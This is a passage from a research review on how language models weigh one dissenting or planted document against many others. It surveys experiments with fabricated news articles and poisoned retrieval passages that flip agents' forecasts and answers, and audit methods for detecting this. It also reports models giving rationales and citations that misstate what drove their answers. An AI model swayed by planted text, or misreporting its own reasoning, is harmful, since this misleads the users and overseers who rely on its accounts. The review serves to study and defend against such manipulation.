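3. The model judges correctly how reliable the report is.
4. The model still reaches the wrong conclusion, because it gives the general rate too little weight.

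The planted Disney article meets conditions 1 and 2, since fines of $2.5 billion are rare and both the article and the question concern Disney. Condition 3 is doubtful. The cab problem states the witness's reliability, so anyone who answers 80% has combined the numbers wrongly, but nobody tells a model how reliable a news article is. A model that wrongly treats the article as almost certainly true can combine the evidence correctly and still change its forecast. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, the models rarely questioned the invented event in their rationales, which suggests that they overestimated the article's reliability more than they neglected the base rate.

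Shavit describes a related mistake about the evidence itself. People can overrate a common sign because they don't allow for how often it appears anyway. A model that follows the casein page may have made this mistake by overlooking how common such warnings are.

The local pharmacy report does not meet condition 2. The general rate, which the survey measures, is the answer to the pharmacy question, whereas in the cab problem it is background to a question about one cab. The mistake in the pharmacy case is to generalize from a small, non-random sample, so "base-rate neglect" describes it only loosely.

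In the dairy example, nine documents take the place of the base rate. You can use them to set the odds before reading the tenth, and the arithmetic is then the same as in the cab example. But tests with a single stated rate don't show how a model weighs documents against one another.

Larger models often avoid the textbook version of the mistake. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, all now old, on classic psychology questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. The item labeled base-rate neglect is actually the Linda problem, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The models' training data may also have included these famous puzzles and their solutions.

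*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o used base rates quite accurately when working out someone's profession. But they judged a person who had reasoned the same way to be incompetent and immoral. A model that checks another model's rationale might therefore object to a sound use of base rates, although the study didn't test that.

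Outside puzzles that state the base rate, models have to estimate it themselves. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and estimate its opponent's hand. It gave weak hands a 17% probability, when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the strength of the new evidence was only about 0.06. This is one older model in one game, but it shows that a good score on puzzles with stated base rates may be a poor guide to performance outside them.

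Nor do models always neglect base rates. The agent that predicted another change to the EU's Iran sanctions relied on one too heavily.

### Position and date

The order of the documents can also affect a conclusion. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two items and then swapped the order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. On multiple-choice opinion questions, all three picked the first option in 77% to 79% of cases, compared with 37% expected by chance.

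Studies differ on whether models favor earlier or later evidence. Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier work in which larger models favored later evidence. Igoe and colleagues found that one of the models they had trained favored earlier evidence, but this changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.26. When a supporting and an opposing result appeared together, their combined effect on the untrained Qwen3 differed from the sum of their separate effects by a factor of about 5.7. How a model combines conflicting results may therefore matter much more than which one it reads first.

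A document's position alone is unlikely to explain many overrides. If the order were random, one of the nine agreeing pages would get the favored position nine times out of ten. The order is not random, because search favors pages that repeat the question's wording, but rank made almost no difference in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The stage at which a document arrived mattered much more.

A document's date can affect its weight independently of its position. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models were more confident and more accurate with recent findings than with older ones. Preferring newer evidence is often right, as with the minister who may have resigned that morning. It is a mistake when the newer evidence hardly bears on the question, as with the year-end targets that raised one model's two-day forecast for the S&P 500.

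### Training to rely on supplied text

Training models to use the documents they receive may teach them to trust documents too much. Kim and colleagues speculate that models learn mostly from well-founded text and get little practice with unreliable evidence.

There is good evidence that models rely on the text they are given. In *MedMeta* (2026), models read abstracts of medical studies and wrote the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The models often failed to notice and reject incorrect evidence. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) found that misleading text lowered accuracy on questions about public companies, though larger models resisted it better. Neither experiment compared different kinds of training, so they can't show that training causes this reliance.

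The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared a trained search agent with the model it was built from. The difference was small, which suggests that this training was not the main cause.

A deeper problem with this explanation is that the nine pages that call milk harmless are supplied text too, so a habit of trusting supplied text should favor them at least as much as the page about casein. The habit can explain why a model abandons a correct answer from memory after reading one wrong document, as in *ClashEval*, but it explains why a model follows one document over nine only if training also taught the model to prefer some kinds of document, such as those that state an answer outright.

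When true and false text appear together, models don't always follow the false part. Kim and colleagues took passages that contained the right answer and added sentences contradicting half of what they said. GPT-3.5 got 84.7% of the science questions right with the mixed passages and 84.1% with the originals. It got 67% right with no passage, so it was using the passages and apparently picked out the true sentences. But each mixed passage still contained all the original sentences, which outnumbered the false ones two to one.

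### Sycophancy and confirmation bias

Documents can sway a language model even when the user hasn't expressed a view. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 contentious issues, such as whether schools should require uniforms, and recorded the side each model took. The arguments came from a website run by Encyclopedia Britannica. They worded the questions neutrally to exclude sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user's opinions. Even with this wording, the models changed their positions on many issues. These were matters of opinion, however, so a change of position doesn't show that the model gave the arguments too much weight.

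*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy with Bayes' rule. It prompts a model to estimate how probable a claim is, and how probable a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. From these estimates, it calculates the probability the model should assign to the claim after seeing the evidence, and compares this with the probability the model reports.

The same method could detect some overrides. Suppose a model estimates that an article is twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false, but multiplies its odds on the claim by 20 after reading the article. The model has updated more than its own estimate justifies. The method would miss the error if the model estimated that the article was 20 times as likely and multiplied its odds by 20, when the correct figure for both is 2.

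Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes, usually makes it harder for a dissenting source to override the rest of the evidence. In the forecasting experiments, for example, the planted article contradicted the model's own forecast. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) reports a model that described Hanoi's Old Quarter as nearly uninhabited, although the figures in its input contradicted this. In *MILLSTONE*, for 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the model's answers took one side before it had read any arguments. On some issues, the answers did not change even when all the arguments favored the other side.

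Confirmation bias can also look like override. If a model already leans toward the answer that milk makes colds worse, it may cite the casein page and dismiss the other nine because they contradict that answer. The page then appears to have determined the answer, but the model would have given the same one without it. Asking the model the question with no documents would reveal this.

### Local detail

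People often find one person's story more persuasive than a statistic. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), which cites earlier research, this is well established for topics that arouse strong emotions. Models learn from text written by people and may have picked up the same preference.

No experiment found so far varies only how local a report is while keeping its claim, length, source and opposing documents the same. The closest is another part of Kim and colleagues' study, which compared highly detailed evidence with general statements on the same science questions. The detailed evidence made the models more confident and less accurate, perhaps because the extra detail made the answer harder to find. However, this comparison included no opposing documents, and a detailed text need not be local. A long explanation of how vaccines work, for example, applies everywhere.

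Some newer tests treat scope as a separate problem. *MisleadQA* (2026) asks models whether a passage concerns the same entity, time and place as the question, and tells them to ignore whether the passage is true. *GeoRisk-RAG* (2026) has a category for passages about a smaller area than the one in the question. These tests can show whether a model or search system gets the scope wrong, but measuring how much a local report changes a conclusion requires a different design.

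An experimenter could write three versions of the same account of a drug shortage, set in one town, one province and the whole country, and give a model each version with the same national survey. The national version should change the model's estimate of the national shortage the most, and the town version should barely change it. If all three changed the estimate equally, the model would be ignoring scope. If the town version changed it the most, the local setting itself would be giving the account extra weight.

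## When repetition and majorities win instead

Some experiments have found almost the opposite of override. Models followed whichever side took up more of their input, even if all of that side's text came from one source. In the dairy example, this tendency would usually help, because nine pages oppose the one about casein. It would do harm if the nine were copies of one mistaken article and the tenth reported a careful trial.

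### How many documents it takes to change an answer

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) presents GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents for studying groups of documents. A language model wrote the questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for a positive and a negative version of each question, kept the most relevant paragraph from each page, and kept only questions with at least one document on each side. That left about nine documents per question, with nearly equal numbers for yes and no overall.

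Four models answered each question first from their training alone and then with the documents. They changed their answers on only 10% to 22% of the questions. Their final answers matched the majority of the documents 68% to 73% of the time, but the majority didn't necessarily cause the match, since a model trained on the web may already give the answer that most web pages support.

Naphade then took 200 questions and, for each, supplied up to ten documents that all opposed the model's first answer. In one version the documents were distinct, and in the other they were another language model's paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how many answers changed and, for those that did, the average number of documents it took.

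| Model | Changed by distinct documents | Documents needed | Changed by paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Many answers changed after just one document. Every change takes at least one document, so if the average is 1.27, at most 27% of the changes could have needed more than one. A single document was therefore enough to change at least 46% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers (73% of 62.9%). The same reasoning gives minimums of 32% to 44% for the other models. This fits the forecasting experiments, in which one article was often enough when no other document contradicted it.

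The paraphrases eventually changed more answers than the distinct documents did, by 6 to 12 points. With Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents changed more answers when there were one or two, and paraphrases changed more after that. The distinct documents should have had more effect, because the paraphrases add no evidence. Naphade compares this result to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement more accurate after meeting it repeatedly, and suggests that models treat repetition as if it were agreement.

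The comparison has weaknesses, though. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, so many questions would run out of distinct documents well before reaching ten, while a model can write any number of paraphrases. That alone could give the paraphrases more chances to change an answer. The wording may matter too, because the distinct documents already lead when there is only one document and no repetition, so that early lead must come from some difference between the texts.

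In another version, Naphade gave the model one document on each side before adding more. Fewer answers changed, and the paraphrases lost some of their advantage. With Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents now had the greater effect, although paraphrases still did better in some tests of smaller models. Repetition seems to work best when nothing in the input contradicts it.

Document order had a small effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its first answer when the supporting document came before the opposing one rather than after it.

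### Two copies against a government source

*Whose Facts Win?* separates repetition from agreement more cleanly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or event. Each model chose between the two answers, and the researchers measured how its probabilities changed when they attributed each table to a source. With one table per side, the models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

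The researchers next gave social media users an advantage in numbers over a government agency, in the following ways.

| Social media side | Average shift from the one-against-one result | Side the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from one user | 30 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6 points | Government |

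Printing the same user's table twice moved the models by 30 points, although it added no evidence. Attributing the second copy to another user added only about 4 points more. By Goldman's standard, a second user can add weight but a repeated statement can't, yet repetition caused most of the shift.

Schuster and colleagues read the models' answers from the probabilities of single letters, so the models could not reason about where the tables came from. In a separate test with one table per side, the researchers also offered "Can't be answered" as an option. This was a sensible choice, but nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less.

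They also compared newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question with newspapers from elsewhere. Most models preferred the local paper, but only slightly. This is relevant to hyper-local reports, but the test varied where the newspaper was based without changing the scope of its claim.

The amount of evidence can also sway a model. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models read positive and negative statements about two groups. In one test, the larger group had 16 positive and 8 negative statements (67% positive), and the smaller had 9 and 4 (69% positive). The models significantly favored the larger group in seven of eight settings. When the groups were the same size, they usually favored the one with the higher positive share. The two shares in the first test are so close that a preference for either group would be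 hard to justify, so the result is evidence that models tend to favor the group with more statements, but not that they make a serious error.

Repetition is common in real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that 18.9% of the articles it sampled had a near-copy at another outlet, in chains that averaged about three articles. Many copies came from wire services, but outlets that share an owner or license one another's articles produced about as many. Searching for the name of a news agency would therefore miss many copies.

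### More planted news

Lu and Zhang varied the number of planted articles in their forecasting experiment. One article flipped 56% of the forecasts it opposed, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. The same language model wrote each article from a different editorial angle, such as a breaking report, an expert roundtable or a market analysis.

The average forecast started at 49%. One article raised it by 13 points and ten raised it by 27, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.7 with one article and 3.3 with ten. If the model had treated the ten articles as independent, the factor would have been 1.7¹⁰, or about 200. Instead, the ten had the effect of a little over two independent articles, which is roughly what the formula for correlated reports gives at a correlation of 0.4. This calculation is rough, partly because it uses averages and the system's search missed some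 of the articles.

The forecaster therefore did not simply add up the articles, and it had no way to detect that they shared an author. The "corroboration illusion" in the paper's title fairly describes what the articles created, but the increase from 56% to 89% doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned badly about them.

The individual cases are harder to defend. For example, the forecaster first gave a 15% chance that Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. After reading five invented articles about missing reserves and regulatory findings, it gave 95%. In this and two similar cases, the forecaster cited the articles in its rationale as "recent confirmed developments" and explicitly discounted the base rate.

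Lu and Zhang also tested a more cautious forecaster, which kept at most five articles instead of ten and applied a stricter relevance test. It was more accurate on ordinary news but easier to mislead. After they subtracted the effect of adding balanced articles, five planted articles moved its average forecast by 22 points, compared with 18 for the ten-article version. This is probably because the system's relevance filter scored planted articles 5.8 out of 6 on average and genuine ones 3.4, so strict filtering mostly removed genuine news. Planted articles took an average of 3.7 of the five places.

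When planted articles made up at least three quarters of what the forecaster kept, the average shift was 39 points. The researchers didn't set that share directly, and it was probably highest on questions with little genuine coverage, where the forecaster also had less evidence against the planted articles.

### One misleading passage in three

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) directly set the share of misleading passages. Each model answered questions from a collection of common misconceptions and received three passages with each question, of which none, one, two or all three were misleading. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer, and covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from memory.

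| Misleading passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One of three | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two of three | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three of three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Adding a single misleading passage had little effect here. Of the 74 questions GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory, it lost 28 with no misleading passages, which is already high, and three more with one. The accurate passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and nobody checked that they contained the answer. Some probably distracted the model or contained nothing useful, so the second row isn't a clean test of two accurate passages against a false one.

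The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The passages had no publisher or date, so the models had to judge reliability by the text.

### When models set dissent aside

A model can also find a dissenting report and give it too little weight. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked agents built on eight recent models to forecast 287 events from information published before July 1, 2026. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models put the chance at 72% to 99%, but the film took $43.1 million. Most published forecasts were well above $56.6 million, and the agents that also found pessimistic ones treated them as "tail risk", an unlikely extreme.

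That was lower than every published forecast, so the dissenters were right to predict less than the majority did, but their forecasts were still too high. A single film can't show that an 85% forecast was a mistake, since events with an 85% chance fail to happen about one time in seven. A 99% forecast is harder to excuse because it allows almost no chance that the forecasters were all making the same mistake, which is quite likely if they rely on the same early surveys of audience interest.

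Other questions in the same collection went the opposite way. One was whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by September 15. All eight models gave a launch at most a 40% chance when they had only a news archive, but four rose to between 50% and 75% when they had web search instead. Two of those four cited a possible launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the program, who expected the launch at the end of 2026 or later. No launch took place by the deadline.

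Another question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by the same date. The agents found a production schedule of many months for one gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. But the Mint released a $1 coin on a faster schedule that it hadn't announced. The schedule the agents found was accurate but covered only one of the coins in question, the same scope mismatch as in the pharmacy example.

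Wang, Wang and Deng chose these cases from the few questions whose research records they read closely. The cases show that current agents can make either kind of mistake, but not how often they do. Across the collection, research corrected the models' average forecast on 41 questions and misled it on 11.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports rates for a similar test in medicine. They had the small model Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions eight times each and selected the questions on which all eight answers agreed. In one set of exam questions, the model was unanimous on 746 and wrong on 100 of those. It then searched for evidence against its answer and answered eight more times with that evidence in its input.

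Across three sets of questions, the majority moved away from 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong original answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, so most of the wrong answers survived. The documents themselves caused the changes, because without them an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

The model may still have been sensible to keep its answers. In a version with a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones changed. Out of 746 answers, that is 12 wrong ones and about 23 right ones, so two thirds of the answers that changed had been right. A model that gave the counter-evidence more weight might have lost even more right answers. A wrong answer that stayed the same also doesn't prove that the model ignored good evidence, since the search may not have found any.

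The eight agreeing answers are also not a majority of sources. They all come from one model, so they share its mistakes.

A model sometimes omits a minority view because it fails to recall it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 obscure questions on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The 32 models tested received no documents. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on 45.3%. Omitting an account isn't always a fault, because on some questions, such as Mother Teresa's birth date, only one account can be correct.

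Pan and colleagues also counted the documents behind each account in a large collection of web text. Models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared in more documents, and more likely to give only one when the more common one did. The researchers didn't know what text each model had learned from, so these are only correlations. The correlations suggest that repetition during training has an effect like repetition in the input.

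When documents in the input disagree, a model may also leave the disagreement out of its answer. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) planted contradictory statements in long texts and found that models overwhelmingly gave a single answer without mentioning the conflict. Yet in Naphade's tests, models detected conflicts about 90% of the time when asked about them. A model that can notice a problem may still not account for it in its answer, as with the fabricated news that models could identify but still followed.

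### Why the results differ

The experiments have conflicting results partly because the evidence against the single document varies between them. The table lists some experiments in which the amount or form of that evidence is clear.

| Experiment | Evidence against the single document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Stadie's planted news | Four genuine passages, mostly silent on the invented event | The article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts it opposed |
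| *DRNoise*, original version | Records that refute the article only in combination | GPT-5.4 switched 84% of its correct answers |
| *DRNoise*, with a direct true report | One plain statement of the right answer and a chain of records | GPT-5.4 switched 36% |
| Shah and Ozgur's false article | Several articles that plainly state the right answer | GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18% |
| *Whose Facts Win?* | Two copies of an equally direct table | The copies won |
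| Yigit-Sert | Two Wikipedia passages of uncertain relevance | GPT-4o lost 4 points more of its correct answers |

Experimenters have tested the effect of numbers by adding documents to one side while keeping the question the same. The answers usually moved further toward that side. In Zhu and colleagues' long reports, however, planted documents after the first made little difference. The two versions of *DRNoise* also provide a proper test of directness.

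A simple hypothesis would explain most of the table. Suppose that each passage gets a weight for how directly it answers the question, and that the model's support for a side is

support for a side = total weight of its passages / total weight of all passages

If a direct passage has a weight of 1 and a vaguely related one has a weight of 0.1, one dramatic article alongside four vague passages gets 1/1.4, or 71%, of the support. Two identical tables get two thirds of the support against one conflicting table. Nine pages that plainly call milk harmless get 90% against the casein page. Under this hypothesis, a lone article and a set of copies both win because the model's conclusion depends on the amount of direct text and hardly at all on its source.

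This is conjecture. No experiment found so far varies both the number of opposing documents and their directness. Shah and Ozgur's result also doesn't fit it well, because several direct articles contradicted the false one and GPT-5 still gave wrong answers after reading some of them. The false article was first in the list, and in their worked example it explained why the others were wrong. Either could have given it more weight, but Shah and Ozgur didn't test them separately.

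*ClashEval* found that a model's prior belief also matters. Many of the experiments in which a lone document won used recent or invented events, about which the model had little or no prior knowledge. The unanimous medical answers are the opposite case, since a model that gives the same answer eight times out of eight presumably has a strong prior belief in it.

But misleading text can still make a model answer wrongly when it knows the right answer. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory and only 42.0% with misleading text in its input. *IRB* (2026) found that leading models tend to keep an answer they know when a search fails. The two results seem to conflict, but *IRB* counted a search as failed when it didn't return all the right documents. Text that omits the answer gives a model much less reason to abandon its own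 answer than text that states a false one.

Instructions in the prompt affect how easily a document sways a model. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. Models abandoned correct answers 10.9 to 13.5 points more often when the prompt told them to put the documents first than when it let them rely on what they already knew. Naphade's prompt for probabilities told models to use only the information provided, which probably made them easier to sway.

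The evidence on model size is weaker. Naphade compared ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the average change in their probabilities after reading the documents. The curve falls from about 18 points for the smallest model to 12 for the largest, and size accounts for less than half of the variation. Naphade also reports a change of only 0.7 points for Llama-3.1-70B, which is hard to reconcile with either the curve or the 12% of the model's answers that changed. That figure is close to the difference between the model's average probabilities before and after reading, where increases and decreases cancel out.

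Models of the same size can also differ greatly. In the medical tests, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers and up to 28.3% of its right ones, several times the rates for Qwen3-8B. Larger models can have either fault. Repetition swayed all 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?*, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and planted news swayed even much newer commercial models such as GPT-5.6.

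## How to tell whether one source decided the answer

A good way to find out why a model reached a conclusion is to change the documents, run the model again and see whether the conclusion changes. Reading the model's rationale or asking it which documents mattered is easier but unreliable, because a model can describe a conflict in its sources and then answer as if there were none.

### What models write about their sources

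*Cherry-pick Override* tested models as judges on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. In one version, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list in its input. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and for 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. The typical list had two opposing items.

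The models could also recognize many of these conflicts when asked separately. In the main version, without the lists, GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 44 of the claims. When asked in a new conversation whether the same evidence pointed both ways, it answered yes for 29 of the 44 and quoted a passage for each side. For claims where a one-sided verdict had been correct, it answered yes only 8% of the time.

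Some of the one-sided verdicts may have been right, however. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a caution about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models called the claim refuted, which is fair despite the dataset's label. When two people reviewed 20 claims, one marked three as truly conflicting and the other marked two different ones. The study also didn't compare the strength of the two sides, so it can't show how often a model followed the weaker one. It does show that a model can list opposing evidence and still give a verdict that doesn't reflect any conflict.

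Zhang and Stadie found a similar gap in forecasts. For 41 stock questions, they planted two articles arguing for opposite directions as the first and second of the five passages. Two equally strong articles should roughly cancel out and leave most forecasts too small to act on. Without either article, 68% of forecasts were that small. With both, only 31% were, about the same as with one, and the typical forecast was 1.9 times as large as without them. Of the 614 rationales, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none expressed doubt about the direction.

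Planting the second article alongside the first reduced the share of forecasts that went the first article's way from 86% to 44%. The models apparently sided with one article each time instead of settling on a forecast in between.

In 29% of runs with one planted article, the AIA Forecaster's supervising model wrote that the story rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs, because the system's rules required high confidence. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast toward the planted article. The rule prevents the supervisor from overruling ten agents without high confidence. But because doubt about a source tends to lower confidence, it seldom changes the final forecast.

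A model's stated confidence is no better as a warning sign. When Kim and colleagues added contradictory sentences to passages containing the right answer, GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions was 94.5%, compared with 94.3% for the original passages. Its accuracy was also about the same, so lower confidence wasn't warranted, but a reader could not have used its confidence to tell which passages contained a conflict.

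Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for a random guess. The test is hard because if five documents make the same point, removing any one of them changes little, and the right answer may depend on tiny differences.

Models are much better at identifying the source of a wrong answer when only one document supports it. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, planted one false document among five and collected 3,000 wrong answers. When asked, the models identified the planted document about 82% of the time. However, they may have only matched the wrong answer to the document that states it, which requires no insight into how they reached the answer.

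The opposite mistake is to name a source that made no difference. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models a user's suggested answer and told them to end each response by naming any outside information it depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but at most once in four runs without it. Nine of the models named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71% of them, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its statements were almost no help in telling the two kinds apart. Four smaller open models became much more accurate at reporting which suggestions had influenced them after further training on the results of such removal tests. These results are for users' suggestions, and the rates for documents may differ.

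Citations have the same weakness, because a model can write an answer first and then attach whichever passage fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of up to 57% for some systems.

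### Removing one document

The most direct test is to remove the suspect document, leave everything else alone and run the model again. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines the effect of a document *d* on a conclusion as

effect of *d* = P(conclusion | all documents) − P(conclusion | all documents except *d*)

Removing the document from the collection that a research agent searches, as *DRNoise* did, captures its whole effect, including any searches the agent skipped because of it. If you instead remove it from the final input and keep the other fetched documents, you see only how the model weighs what it reads.

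Comparing the effects of removing individual documents can be misleading. Suppose a model gives all ten pages in the dairy example equal weight, so the chance that it advises against milk is one in ten. Removing the casein page lowers this chance by 10 percentage points, to zero. Removing one of the other nine raises it by about 1 point, to one in nine. The casein page appears nine times as influential as any other page, although the model gives them all equal weight. It is fairer to compare removing the casein page with removing the other nine together.

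If two identical documents support an answer, removing either one may not change it, so each appears to have no effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem in groups of cooperating models, where a duplicate can replace whichever model the researchers remove. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) points out that real retrieval systems don't reliably filter out duplicated sentences.

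The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this problem. It considers every order in which you could add the documents and averages how much the result changes when you add a given document. If two copies of a document are each enough to produce the answer alone, each gets half the credit. But ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and each subset needs its own model runs, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the method feasible only for small numbers of documents.

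Removing documents in groups, such as all the reprints of one wire story, takes less compute than removing them one at a time. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) uses one test that removes every document the model cited and another that keeps only those. If the answer stays the same without the documents it cites, the citations probably don't explain it.

Gerami and colleagues take a different approach and give the model each document by itself. Their influence score for document *i* is

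score of *i* = *H*(answers | all documents) − *H*(answers | document *i* alone)

where *H* measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. The planted document had the highest score in 86% of the wrong answers, slightly better than the 82% from prompting the models. However, the first term is the same for every document in a set, so the ranking depends only on which document produces the steadiest answers by itself. The score doesn't check whether those answers agree with the final one. A clear and accurate document that the model ignored could therefore rank first.

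### Adding, swapping and reordering

You can also add documents, rather than remove them, until the answer changes. Naphade's flip threshold is the smallest number of opposing documents needed to change it. To test a dissenting report, you can start with it alone and add documents from the other side. In the earlier example of ten reports against one, three independent reports were enough to outweigh the dissenting one. If a model's answer changes only after eight, the model is either giving the dissenting report too much weight or treating the others as partly copies of one another.

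An average flip threshold leaves out the answers that never changed, which were about a third of the total in Naphade's tests with distinct documents. The first change may also be due to chance. If random variation alone has a 5% chance of flipping an answer at each step, the chance of at least one flip in ten steps is about 40%. The threshold should therefore be the point after which the new answer persists.

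A control document shows whether the model is responding to the dissenting claim or just to the presence of another page. Zhang and Stadie's genuine control article was less dramatic than the planted one. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses a closer match, replacing a supporting document with sentences of similar length and structure about something else. For the casein page, a good control would be an equally long popular article that repeats the question just as directly but says milk is harmless. If that article shifted answers in milk's favor as much as the casein page shifts them against it, the model would be responding to directness rather than to anything about casein.

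Reordering the sources tests whether their position affects the answer. When Zhang and Stadie swapped their two opposing articles, the share of forecasts that followed the article originally placed first fell from 44% to 35%. Being first therefore added about 9 points, and most of the remaining difference between the articles came from their content.

### How many runs it takes

All of these tests compare one run with another, but two runs on the same documents can also differ. In Zhang and Stadie's re-runs without a planted article, taking the median of eight forecasts cut the share of decisions that changed by chance from 18% to 9%.

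The hosting service can also affect a model's verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* ran one open model through two services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims. Nobody repeated the runs on a single service, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the difference. A tester should still keep the service and the model version fixed.

A handful of runs can be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Suppose the rule that Zhou and colleagues used is applied with four runs without the suggestion, and the model gives the suggested answer half the time whether or not it sees the suggestion. The rule would still classify the suggestion as influential about 16% of the time.

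Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested each set-up on the same 500 tasks. Detecting a 2-point improvement took about 9 runs through all the tasks, and a 1-point improvement took about 36.

### An audit of the dairy answer

Suppose a system has read the ten dairy pages and advised against drinking milk with a cold. You run each version below 40 times and count the replies that advise against milk. The numbers are invented.

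| Version | Replies against milk, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No pages | 3 |
| All ten pages, casein page first | 24 |
| The same again | 22 |
| Casein page removed | 4 |
| Casein page replaced by a similar article that calls milk harmless | 3 |
| Casein page moved to last place | 19 |
| Casein page alone | 36 |

With the casein page, 60% of replies advise against milk, and without it 10% do. The difference is 50 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error in such a difference, is

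√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 40) ≈ 0.09

or 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 32 to 68 points, so random variation can't explain the effect.

The model rarely gives this advice without documents, as the first row shows, which rules out confirmation bias as the main cause. The replacement article has the same format as the casein page but doesn't produce the advice, so the page's claim is responsible. The page seems to have less effect when moved to last place, with the advice appearing in 19 replies instead of 24, but that difference is about 12 percentage points with a standard error of 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 60% to 50%, you would need nearly 400 runs of each version.

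A single pair of runs, one with the page and one without, would have been weak evidence. If the page had no effect and the system advised against milk 60% of the time, the two runs would still give different answers 48% of the time. If you deleted the page and the answer changed, you could easily be wrong to blame the page.

### Large influence without override

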